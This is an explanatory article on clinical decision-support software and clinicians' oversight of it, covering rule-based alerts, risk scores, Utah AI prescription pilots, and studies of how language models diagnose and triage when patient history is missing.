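# Clinicians' oversight of decision-support recommendations and the information patients hold

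## What is clinical decision support, and what is the overseeing clinician meant to do?

A clinical decision-support system is software that combines medical knowledge with data about one patient to give a clinician an alert, an estimate or a recommendation. Many run inside the electronic health record, the digital chart that holds a patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results and notes. A doctor prescribing a drug may see a warning that it interacts badly with another drug on the patient's list. A nurse may see that a patient's estimated risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has risen. In both cases the clinician decides what to do about the output and is expected to catch any errors in it.

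In *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020) trace the first computer-based systems to the 1970s, when they were time-consuming to use, connected poorly to other systems and mostly stayed in universities. A working system needs medical knowledge in a form that computers can use, information about the individual patient, and a way to combine the two in time to be useful, according to *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology. Experts can check the medical knowledge once and reuse it for thousands of patients, but the patient information has to be right for each one.

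### Four kinds of system

ONC's definition includes reference pages and note templates, which rarely give a clinician anything to overrule. Four other kinds of tool do give clinicians something to overrule.

The oldest kind of decision support is the rule-based alert. Experts write medical knowledge as IF–THEN statements, and the software checks whether the patient's data meet the IF condition. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert for people who have had a splenectomy (removal of the spleen), who need vaccinations because they are more vulnerable to certain infections. The software searched the problem list, the part of the record where clinicians enter a patient's conditions, and prompted the doctor if it found a splenectomy there. Anyone can read a rule like this and see why it fired. But the rule depends on the one field it searches, so no alert appeared if the splenectomy was recorded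 elsewhere but not on the problem list.

A risk score gives an estimate and usually doesn't specify the next step. *The Value of Clinical Decision Support in Healthcare* (Schäfer, Lajmi and colleagues, 2025) reviews products including ColonFlag, which uses a person's age, sex and recent blood count to identify people at high risk of colorectal cancer so that they can be screened first. Developers derive such scores from earlier patients' data instead of writing the rules by hand, and a doctor can't redo the calculation at her desk. She can still ask whether the inputs leave out something relevant about this patient, such as a parent who had bowel cancer.

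Image readers look for disease in scans and photographs. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist, a hormone specialist, who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a lump that looks like a harmless cyst. The AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer. She is better placed than the doctor with the ColonFlag result because she can look at the picture herself and form her own view. But she can't settle the disagreement by looking harder, since either she or the tool could be wrong.

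The newest kind of decision support is the assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a text-trained AI model that can read notes, hold a conversation and write clinical advice. *AMIE* is a research system of this kind, and *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) presents a restricted version, g-AMIE. g-AMIE interviews the patient about symptoms and history but gives no individual medical advice, and a primary care physician authorises the clinical decision later. Unlike an alert or a risk score, which works on data that somebody else collected, g-AMIE collects its own data, so a question it fails to ask leaves a gap in the information used at every later step.

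### Three positions for the clinician

Oversight is a clinician's review of a recommendation, with the power to accept, change or reject it before it affects the patient. A decision not to follow the recommendation is called an override. Regulators in North America and Europe recommend such review, and people in the field often call the reviewer the "human in the loop". The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price describes this person as the professional who decides whether and how to act on an algorithm's output. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says the clinician's job is changing "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". A doctor who used to work out a diagnosis from scratch now starts with one suggested by the software.

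How much the reviewer can do depends largely on her place in the process. In the most familiar arrangement, she must approve each output before anything happens. In a consulting room, she has usually just spoken to the patient as well. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* describes the human in the loop as someone "who presumably knows the patient", which is an important assumption.

The physician may instead provide asynchronous oversight, which means reviewing a case after a patient interview that she did not conduct. g-AMIE works this way. She can review the case when she has time, but she starts from what the interview produced rather than from the patient. In g-AMIE, no decision is made until she has reviewed the case, but in other arrangements the patient may already be taking the drug when she reviews it.

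The clinician may instead monitor a system that acts by itself. She sees a sample of its decisions, plus whatever the software, a pharmacist or a patient refers to her.

One product can pass through all of these. Doctronic is a chatbot that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah if a licensed clinician has prescribed the drug before. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after the fact. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

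A second Utah company, Nolla Health, plans the same progression for first-time acne prescriptions, which its app bases on a questionnaire and a face scan. According to the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions before physician review, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. In the last stage, review covers a monthly 10% sample and every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a human.

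Only the first stage of each pilot is oversight in the strict sense, because that is the only stage in which a doctor reviews each prescription before it is issued. A doctor who finds a mistake a week later can still phone the patient and prevent similar mistakes, but can't prevent the original one. When doctors review a 10% sample, the other 90% of prescriptions get no routine review.

### What a check requires

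To catch an error in a recommendation, a clinician has to notice that something is wrong, know what would be right, and be able to act on that knowledge.

In practice, a clinician may be able to do one of these things but not another. Suppose the thyroid lump really is a harmless cyst. A family doctor who reads the AI's warning in a report might find it odd, perhaps because an earlier scan was clear, but still have no idea what the lump is. The endocrinologist holding the probe can tell that it is a cyst, but has more difficulty acting on that knowledge. Toro-Tobon points out that to override the tool she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and that she is exposed to liability if the algorithm turns out to be right. If she accepts the warning, the patient may go through a needless procedure, but she has much less to explain.

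*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, gives a similar list for AI in general. An effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable "epistemic access" to the relevant aspects of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power is the ability to act, and epistemic access covers both noticing and knowing. The other two conditions concern the overseer's own state. A doctor at the end of a long shift, or one who mainly wants to clear the queue, may let errors through even if she has all the knowledge and authority she needs.

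"Epistemic access" includes knowing the relevant facts about the patient as well as understanding the algorithm, though much of the discussion about oversight concerns the algorithm. A clinician can understand an algorithm perfectly and still lack a fact about the patient. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), touches on this when it calls "clinician checks output" insufficient, "given the limited information a clinician has in an interaction".

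### Two kinds of error

A hypothetical case shows why the missing fact matters. A woman's blood pressure is above target at a routine visit. Her record lists two blood-pressure drugs, and the decision-support system advises adding a third.

This is sensible on the record. A third drug is a normal next step if two haven't brought the pressure down, and a careful colleague who read the same chart would probably agree. But the woman has stopped taking one of the two because she can't afford it. She is getting only half of her treatment, so the combination hasn't failed. A third prescription gives her another bill to pay, and if she later finds the money and takes all three, her pressure could fall too low. She needs a cheaper version of the drug she stopped taking, or help paying for it.

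In a second version of the story, she takes both drugs faithfully. According to her record, her face and throat once swelled up after she took an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, yet the system recommends an ACE inhibitor as the third drug. This advice is also bad, and more dangerous, but the fact that makes it bad was already in the data.

The ACE inhibitor recommendation is a reasoning error, meaning that it is wrong given the data the system had. A second doctor, a pharmacist or another piece of software could find the error in the same data without meeting the patient. The advice to the woman who stopped her drug is a missing-information error, because it fits the data the system had but is wrong for her due to a relevant fact that was absent. To find this error, somebody has to get the missing fact from outside that data. The advice is also a contextual error, meaning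 a care plan that is wrong because it ignores the patient's circumstances or behaviour.

The remedy depends on where the missing fact is. The splenectomy alert failed because the fact was in the record but not in the field that the software searched, and a doctor who read the whole chart could make up for that. In other cases the fact is in a different organisation's files, and better links between databases would help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a full health record with the pharmacy dispensing history that Doctronic consults, and notes that a prescription may still look active in the dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug at a recent visit.

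The woman's reason for stopping her drug may not be in any database. Someone who checked her refills might notice a gap and suspect that she had stopped, but wouldn't learn why. Her reason is patient-held information, meaning facts that the patient knows and the record may lack, such as symptoms, medicines actually taken, circumstances and preferences. Getting this information takes elicitation, which means asking, listening and following up.

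Software can also ask the patient questions. The Doctronic agreement lists eight topics for the chatbot to cover, including side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working. Cost and missed doses are not on the list, though a question about how often the patient takes the drug might reveal them. She must also send a photograph of the label or bottle, which proves that she was prescribed the drug but not that she takes it.

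The distinction also affects how to read the safety targets in these pilots. Nolla Health must reach 95% agreement between its AI and the physicians before moving to the next stage. For a third Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce asks for more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests. If the physicians see only what the AI collected, high agreement is decent evidence that reasoning errors are rare, but very weak evidence about missing-information errors, because a doctor and an AI that lack the same fact will tend to agree.

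### Following and rejecting advice

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms describe how a decision turned out, so applying them requires an independent way of knowing whether the advice was good. An override therefore does not prove good oversight. The endocrinologist who overrules the thyroid tool may be sparing her patient a biopsy or missing a cancer.

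One proposed cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. AHRQ associates it with time pressure and heavy workloads. It finds this ironic because hospitals often bring in AI tools to reduce workloads, and clinicians may have to check less carefully to get that benefit. A related problem is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is nearly always right. Sutton and colleagues describe a cause of under-reliance called alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many trivial warnings that they start to dismiss important ones too.

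A doctor who gives the woman a third drug has over-relied on the system, though perhaps not because of automation bias. The doctor could have read the whole chart, looked up the guideline and thought carefully about the decision. More scrutiny of the chart would only have made the advice look better. Slowing down and looking again is a good remedy for the ACE inhibitor mistake, but it helps with the unaffordable drug only if the doctor also asks the woman what she takes.

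General suspicion of the software wouldn't help either. If she had been taking both drugs, her record would have looked the same, but the recommendation would have been right, and a doctor who rejected it would have left her blood pressure too high.

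## How do these systems use patient information, and what happens when some is missing?

The woman who had stopped taking one of her blood-pressure drugs got bad advice because that information never reached the software. How much harm missing information does, and whether anyone can tell it is missing, depends on how the software turns the record into a recommendation.

### Rules

A rule-based alert reads coded fields, where staff pick from a fixed list instead of writing free text. A rule against the ACE inhibitor mistake might be "IF the doctor orders an ACE inhibitor AND the allergy list contains ACE inhibitors, THEN show a warning." When the doctor places the order, the software searches the allergy list for a code that matches the drug's and shows the warning if it finds one. The rule uses no other part of the patient's history, so if a nurse typed "face swelled up on lisinopril" into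 a note and left the allergy list empty, the software shows no warning.

If a patient's allergy is not recorded, the doctor sees the same screen as she would for a patient with no allergy. Such gaps can be common. Sutton and colleagues report that 71% of patients with the word "splenectomy" in their record did not have it on their problem list, so the vaccination alert could not fire for them. Developers later built a second tool to get splenectomies onto the list, but neither tool would catch one that was done abroad and never recorded.

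Missing information can also trigger a rule. A reminder that appears whenever the record shows no flu vaccine this year will appear for a man who got his at a pharmacy that doesn't share its data. He can easily correct the error by telling the doctor, but many such errors lead to alert fatigue.

### Risk scores

A risk score combines several facts into one probability. Many scores use logistic regression, which has this formula:

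p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as her age or whether a parent had the disease (1 if so, 0 if not). Each b is a weight that the developers estimated from earlier patients' data, and b₀ is a starting value. The sum z can be any number, and the formula converts it into a probability between 0 and 1.

These systems take the patient's history as input variables, so someone has to turn it into numbers first. Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*, distinguish uncertain from ambiguous information. Information is uncertain if we don't know the value but can assign probabilities to the possibilities, which software handles well. It is ambiguous if we can't assign those probabilities. A patient who answers "a bit breathless on some hills, but I've never been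 fit" has told her doctor something useful, but a formula can't use it until someone decides whether it counts as a 1 or a 0.

An invented example shows how informative one item of history can be. Suppose 900 patients come to a clinic with the same complaint, and 90 of them (10%) have a certain disease. Asked one question about their past, 50 of the 90 patients with the disease would answer yes, as would 90 of the 810 without it. A yes is five times as common among patients with the disease (56% against 11%), so its likelihood ratio is 5. A no is half as common among them (44% against 89%), so its likelihood ratio is 0.5.

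In this group, 140 people would say yes and 50 of them have the disease, so a yes puts a patient's risk at 36%. The other 760 would say no and 40 of them have it, so a no puts her risk at 5%. Bayes' theorem gives the same results. A prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying 1/9 by 5 for a yes gives odds of 5 to 9, or 36%, and multiplying it by 0.5 for a no gives odds of 1 to 18, or about 5%.

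If nobody has asked the patient about her history, her estimated risk stays at 10%. That is the right figure given what the clinic knows, though her answer would raise or lower it. Suppose the clinic scans everyone whose risk is above 15%, and her true answer is yes, which would put her over that threshold. She misses her scan whether her answer is recorded as unknown or wrongly coded as no. But a doctor who reads "10%, history not known" can see what to ask her, while the 5% produced by the wrong code would falsely reassure the doctor.

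The logistic formula has no value of x that means "nobody asked". For this one-question score, b₀ is −2.89 and b₁ is 2.30, so that x = 1 gives 36% and x = 0 gives 5%. The developers have to decide what happens to a blank, and their choice changes the result for the same patient:

| What the software does | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Uses a recorded yes | 36% |
| Uses a recorded no | 5% |
| Treats a blank as no | 5% |
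| Replaces a blank with the average answer (0.16) | 7% |
| Switches to a score without this question | 10% |

Filling in the average answer gives 7% instead of 10% because the formula is a curve, and the risk at the average answer is lower than the average of the risks. Software can also require the field to be filled in before it calculates a risk. This is the safest option for the arithmetic, but it is annoying in a busy clinic and tempts people to click "no" to get past the screen. A clinician who sees only the final percentage can't tell which of these happened.

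### Why blanks are not random

People build up a medical record by being ill and seeing doctors, so information isn't missing at random. If it were, developers could estimate the effect of the gaps and correct for it fairly easily. A woman who attends a heart clinic every month has answered questions about her family, smoking and breathing many times, and has had blood tests because somebody suspected a problem. A man who hasn't seen a doctor for six years has an almost empty record. He may be very healthy, or he may be ill and unable to afford a visit.

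This pattern can distort a score from the start. Suppose the developers use old records for the 900 patients above and count every blank as a no. Doctors had recorded the history for 40 of the 50 people who had both the history and the disease, because those people had visited the clinic often, but for only 45 of the 90 who had the history without the disease. The developers therefore find 85 people with a recorded yes, of whom 40 (47%) have the disease. The true figure for people with this history is 36%. The apparent likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 8 because a thorough record is itself a sign of illness.

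The score will now overestimate the risk of a new patient who says yes because a careful interviewer asked her everything. If the man with the empty record has the history, the score will underestimate his risk, because it counts his blank as a no and puts him at about 6%. A blank in the woman's record is better evidence of a no than a blank in his, because somebody has probably asked her. A clinician can partly allow for this by checking when anyone last took a proper history, but the score usually can't.

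### Language models

An LLM has no fixed list of inputs. Software copies text such as notes, test results or the transcript of a consultation into its prompt, and adds an instruction such as "list the possible diagnoses". The model then generates an answer from that text and the patterns it learned in training. History can appear anywhere in the text and in ordinary words, so "spleen out 2009" in an old letter may work as well as a coded entry, which is an advantage over the splenectomy rule. But the history has to be in the prompt, and a tool like AI Consult, which reviews clinicians' notes during a visit, can use only what the clinician has written by then.

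If the doctor never asked when a headache began, the transcript has no sentence about it and no blank field to show that the fact is missing. The model may answer anyway, request the fact, or reply that there isn't enough information to tell. Which happens depends on the model, the instruction, and whether the product lets the model ask someone a question.

An LLM doesn't necessarily do anything like the Bayesian calculation above, either. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 17-year-old girl with abdominal pain, for whom a model's probabilities for five diagnoses add up to 200%. The paper's system multiplies each probability by the one the diagnosis had before the girl's latest answer, then rescales the results so that they total 100%, which puts menstrual cramps at 59%.

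The same team measured how much accuracy a model loses when part of a case is missing. They sorted the information in several hundred published test cases into six categories and hid one category at a time from Llama 3.3-70B, an older open model. Hiding laboratory results cut its diagnostic accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and hiding imaging cut it by 16.6. The drop was about 7 points each for symptoms and examination findings, 3.2 for social history and only 1.1 for past medical history.

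History may matter more than this result suggests. In cases written as tests, a laboratory result often reveals the diagnosis, and the model still had the other five categories of information. The measure also counted only whether the diagnosis was right, so it would miss the harm to the woman who can't afford her drug. Her diagnosis is high blood pressure whether or not the model knows her circumstances, but her treatment goes wrong without them.

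### Twenty-one models and 29 staged cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 written patient cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases unfolded in steps, as they do in a clinic. Each model first had to list the conditions that could explain the patient's problem (a differential diagnosis), then answer questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment as more information arrived. Every model went through every case three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answer key.

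The models did well at the end of a case and badly at the start. Failure rates for the differential diagnosis were often above 80%. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a news release from the researchers' own institution, Mass General Brigham, reports rates above 80% for every model. Failure rates for the final diagnosis were below 40%, according to a commentary on the site Peter Attia MD.

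The 80% figure counts any answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure, so it doesn't mean that the model misses the disease four times out of five. Suppose the key lists six conditions worth considering. A model that names five of them fails, and so does a model that names all six and adds one that the key excludes. With partial credit, accuracy on the same questions is around 75%, according to the commentary. The two figures are compatible. If a model judged each of six conditions correctly 75% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right on only 18% of the questions and fail the other 82%.

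Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely" onto single answers while clinicians keep several possibilities open. This may be true, but the failure rate can't establish it, because a model that kept too many possibilities open would also fail. The comparison between stages has a similar problem. The differential came early, when the model had less information, but a list of six is also harder to get perfectly right than a single diagnosis, however much information the model has.

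The researchers also scored each model by plotting its accuracy in five categories on a radar chart and measuring the enclosed area. These scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than the 81% to 90% for plain accuracy. The researchers think the wider spread shows differences between models that plain accuracy misses. But much of it arises because area grows with the square of the radius, so a model with 80% accuracy in all five categories would score 0.64. The models rank in nearly the same order on both measures.

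Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search where they could, which probably made the models look worse than they would in use. The vignettes are public and could have been in the training data, which may have made the models look better. No clinicians answered the same questions, so nobody knows how often a doctor would have matched the whole answer key. The models received the next batch of information whatever they had answered, so a poor differential never led to the wrong test or a missed finding, as it might with a real patient.

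### A thousand headache consultations

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) varied the amount of history and kept the questions the same, which makes theirs a better test of missing information. They chose headaches because doctors diagnose them almost entirely from what patients tell them. For each of 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses, they generated about 30 patients whose symptoms met the official criteria. A scripted doctor asked each patient standard questions, and a small language model turned the facts of the case into replies, some terse, others rambling or frightened. A full consultation covered 40 clinical features, and the least detailed covered eight.

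Auger and Scott then gave the transcripts to GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, with reasoning set to high, and asked each for a list of possible diagnoses and six decisions about scans, drugs and follow-up. With full histories, the right diagnosis was in 97.5% of GPT-5.2's lists and 84.9% of GPT-5-mini's.

The models gave unsafe advice more often when they had less of the patient's history. Some of the simulated patients had one of seven emergency conditions, including meningitis, brain tumours and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Auger and Scott classed triage as unsafe if the model's advice to such a patient was to manage at home or wait one to six months for a routine appointment. GPT-5.2's triage was unsafe in 7.0% of emergencies when it had the full history and in 42.9% when it had a fifth of it. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. There were only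 about forty emergencies at each level of completeness, so the percentages are imprecise, but increases this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's most alarming figure is weaker evidence because it is based on few cases. Some patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage need a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the spine to look for blood. When the models had 40% of the history or less, they advised against the procedure in 100% of the cases where it was typically indicated, even when they had listed a haemorrhage as a possibility. But the whole simulation included only about 30 haemorrhages. Perhaps a dozen of those came with so little history, and fewer fell within the time window in which the procedure is useful.

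The models also rarely indicated that they lacked information. For scans and lumbar punctures, they could answer that it was "inappropriate to decide" with the information given. GPT-5.2 chose this answer 5.2% of the time with full histories and 13.8% of the time with the least complete ones. Its lists of possible diagnoses averaged 5.28 entries with the full history and 5.27 with a fifth of it. One would expect a doctor who knows eight things about a headache to consider more explanations than one who knows forty. A clinician who reviewed only the list could not tell from its length how much of the history the model had.

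She would do better with the transcript. It doesn't show when the headache began, but she can see from it that nobody asked. This kind of gap is therefore partly visible in the data, and advice that ignores it is partly a reasoning error. It is harder to catch that the woman can't afford a drug, because her record lists two drugs and doesn't look incomplete.

Auger and Scott think the models treated "unknown" as "no", which in the invented clinic means moving from 10% to 5%. But a model could give the same advice without that mistake. Most headaches are harmless, so a model that had almost no information about a patient and stayed at the prior probability would also give an emergency a low probability. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of outpatients with low back pain, fits this second explanation. Given only the main complaint, the two models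 favoured common diseases and often missed multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that can begin as ordinary backache. Their preliminary diagnoses improved once they had the answers to a questionnaire.

Either way, the advice doesn't account for how much worse it is to miss a haemorrhage than to send a patient to hospital unnecessarily. An unnecessary trip takes up her afternoon, but a missed haemorrhage can kill her, so even a fairly small probability of one is reason enough to send her in.

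The simulation made the task harder for the models by giving them four levels of urgency to choose from, with no way to ask for more information, and by ending every transcript with a reassuring statement that the neurological examination was normal. Auger and Scott found that these two models became much less safe as information was removed. They also write that human clinicians become more cautious when a history is thin, but they didn't give the transcripts to any clinicians, so it's unknown how doctors would have done with the same eight facts.

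### Newer models

Tests of newer models show that many still answer too early, and that models now differ widely in how readily they ask for missing information. These tests use different cases and questions, so they can't show whether a successor to GPT-5.2 would send more of the headache patients to hospital.

In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. They divided each note into up to five sections, from the first complaints to the psychologist's tests, and revealed them one at a time. Psychiatrists had already marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified, or judged that even the whole note was not enough to justify one.

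When instructed only to give a diagnosis, most models gave one too soon, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than those given on time. At the first section of the note, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half of the cases where it should have, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. When told they could ask for more information or decline to diagnose, the models diagnosed too soon less often, but they failed to diagnose many patients whose notes were sufficient. Even with the complete note and permission to decline, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient. This last figure is less stable than the others because only about one note in ten was in that group.

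The researchers had different psychiatrists read the same anonymised notes as the models and supply the correct answers. They did not use the hospital's own diagnoses because the clinicians who made them had met the patients and might have relied on things they never wrote down. This is fair to the models, but the test can detect only what a reader of the notes could detect.

The wording of the task matters as well as the model. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain made models decline more safely on medical multiple-choice questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. But in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), the older GPT-4o could choose "insufficient information" and did so in only 38% of the cases where that was the correct answer.

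Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested more recent models in October. They showed the models 50 synthetic patients, each at four levels of completeness, from 25% to 100% of the evidence, without telling them the level. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all make the same choice. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra passed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini, but it ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have hurt its performance. Qwen 3.8 asked for more in 80% of cases at the lowest level, which seems sensible, but also in 50% of cases when it already had all the evidence.

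A hospital that replaces one model with another may therefore get a tool that handles the same gaps in patient information quite differently. Yang and Wu can't say which model behaved best, because nobody had determined when a model should ask for more information. Models that conduct the whole interview can now cover most of the necessary questions, as Claude Opus 5 did in *KlinikeBench (2026)*, where it covered 89.9% of them, but they still have to use the answers well.

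Yang and Wu tested this for Qwen. Whenever it asked for a fact, they compared giving it that fact with giving it one picked at random from the rest of the case. Qwen went on to make a diagnosis 68% of the time with the fact it had requested and 57% of the time with the random one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. About two-thirds of its diagnoses were right in both conditions. On this evidence, seeing the model ask a follow-up question before answering gives a clinician little reason to check the answer less carefully.

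## What do patients know that their records do not?

Auger and Scott decided which parts of the history to hide from their models. In ordinary care, a fact is missing from the record without anyone deciding to leave it out, either because no one asked about it or because the patient told someone who didn't write it down.

### Types of patient-held information

Patients know how their symptoms have developed. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems who had read their doctors' notes (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 2020). One patient had complained for over three months of increasing difficulty breathing, but the note from each visit recorded normal breathing. Decision-support software using those notes might advise routine follow-up for someone who needs heart and lung tests.

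Patients also know which medicines they take, including those they buy without a prescription. Suppose a man with an irregular heartbeat takes supermarket ibuprofen every day for his knees. A system that recommends an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots) won't flag the ibuprofen because it isn't on his medication list, but taking the two together can cause serious bleeding.

Patients may know about reactions they had elsewhere, or illnesses in their family, that are missing from their records. A woman whose throat swelled up after a dose of penicillin in a foreign hospital may have an empty allergy list at home, so the software recommends penicillin for her next infection. Screening software that goes by age alone will recommend that a man of 38 wait several years for his first bowel cancer test, which is bad advice if his mother had the disease at 45.

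A patient's living circumstances can make medically sound advice wrong for them. Health Data Management's *Are Contextual Errors Really A Mystery?* describes a case, written for a study, in which a woman preparing for a hip replacement is the only carer for her adult son, who has muscular dystrophy. Her chart supports the operation, but she can't look after him while she recovers, so it should wait until someone else can.

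Finally, patients know what they want. Another patient in Bell's survey found a note that wrongly described her as not interested in weight-loss surgery. Advice to continue with diet and exercise would be consistent with that note but not with her wishes.

### How much the history contributes to diagnosis

*A History of Patient History Taking* (Zander, 2022) traces the saying that doctors can make 80% of diagnoses from the history alone. Much of the support comes from *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). Doctors at a British outpatient clinic wrote down a diagnosis after taking each new patient's history and again after examining the patient. Two months later, the researchers compared these with the final diagnosis. The diagnosis made after the history was right for 66 of 80 patients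 (82.5%). The examination helped in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven.

But the doctors had also read a referral letter from the patient's general practitioner (GP) before the interview. The final diagnosis matched the GP's in 37 of the 80 patients, including four whom neither doctor could diagnose. The interview led to a different diagnosis from the GP's in 34 patients (43%). In 13 of those, the clinic doctor thought the GP had been wrong, and in most of the rest the GP hadn't offered a diagnosis. The GP presumably got much of the letter's information by talking to the patient, so the 82.5% may be a fair measure of what talking to patients achieves. But it overstates what an interview adds to the letter, which is the relevant measure for software that can read the letter.

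The history's share of diagnoses depends on which patients are counted. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 people whose GPs had referred them for high blood pressure, because a measurement had already made the diagnosis. Counting these patients as diagnosed by examination would have reduced the history's share to 66 of 120, or 55%. The history also came first, so any diagnosis that an examination could have made equally well counted towards the history's share.

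Later studies differ on how often the patient's history leads to the diagnosis. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, cites a 1979 study of 630 patients, in which the history was decisive in 56% of diagnoses, and a 1992 study of US outpatients by Peterson and colleagues, in which it led to the final diagnosis in 76%. An Indian study of the same design, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), found a figure of about 78%.

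The history alone accounted for far fewer diagnoses among patients admitted through an emergency department. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011) studied such patients at an academic hospital in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients*. According to HealthExec's *AIM*, the history alone was the key to about 20% of diagnoses, and the history combined with an examination was the key to another 40%. Emergency patients differ from clinic patients, but the two studies also counted differently. Hampton and colleagues credited the history whenever the doctor's diagnosis was already correct after taking it, while Paley and colleagues asked which combination of sources had been most valuable.

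An LLM can use a good history about as well as these outpatient doctors did. In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, ChatGPT diagnosed 23 of 30 published cases from the history alone and 28 when it also had examination findings and test results. In every case, though, a doctor had already asked the right questions and written up the answers.

None of these designs measures how much the history matters for treatment once the diagnosis has been made. Hampton and colleagues came closest by asking the doctors to predict, before the examination, what would happen to each patient, such as treatment at the clinic or a return to the GP. The doctors were right for 60 of the 80 patients, fewer than for the diagnosis.

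### How often records are wrong or incomplete

Medication lists are the easiest part of the record to check, because a researcher can ask patients what they take. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2010–2012 on 751 Dutch people aged 60 or over who had long-term prescriptions for at least five drugs. Nurses who had been told not to consult the practice's list visited the patients at home and wrote down what each reported taking. The researchers compared these reports with the GP's list and the pharmacist's.

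The three lists differed on at least one prescribed drug for 72% of the patients, and on 22% of all the drugs. They differed more often on drugs taken as needed (38%) than on those with a fixed dose (16%). Sixty-one percent of the patients also took something they had bought without a prescription, though only nine people were taking anti-inflammatory tablets such as ibuprofen.

These figures probably leave out an important kind of error, in which a drug stays on the doctor's list after the patient has stopped taking it. Bosch-Lenders and colleagues sort all of the discrepancies into drugs that only the patient mentioned, drugs missing from the GP's list, drugs missing from the pharmacist's list, and differences in dose. None of these categories would include such an error.

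A Spanish study, *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* (García González, Teixeira-da-Silva and colleagues, 2024), compared the national electronic prescribing record with a list that a pharmacist drew up from other records and interviews with patients or their carers. The two lists matched for only 35.5% of 1,131 patients. About 35% of the discrepancies were errors of commission, meaning that the prescribing record listed a drug the patient wasn't taking. The researchers didn't measure how many of the discrepancies could have harmed anyone.

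In Bell's survey, 21% of the 22,889 patients who had read their notes reported a mistake, and 42% of those patients considered it serious. The most common very serious mistakes concerned diagnoses, followed by medical history, then medicines and allergies. These are mistakes as patients saw them, and some patients were surely wrong. Only 22% of the people invited replied, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. Patients also miss mistakes. Among those who worked in health care, 31% reported a mistake, compared with 19% of everyone else, perhaps because they understood more of what they read.

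Recordings of visits avoid this problem, because researchers can compare the note with what people said. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of 49 visits to US veterans' clinics, 31 notes accurately reflected the issues the patient had raised.

Besnier, Bonnet and Coudert (2026), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, made a similar comparison in France on a larger scale. In 942 first consultations, a GP took notes as usual while an AI tool transcribed the same conversation. The GPs recorded 97 items of family cancer history and the tool recorded 317. For other family history, the counts were 323 and 1,683. Apart from some errors by the tool, the extra items were things the patients had told their doctors and the doctors hadn't written down.

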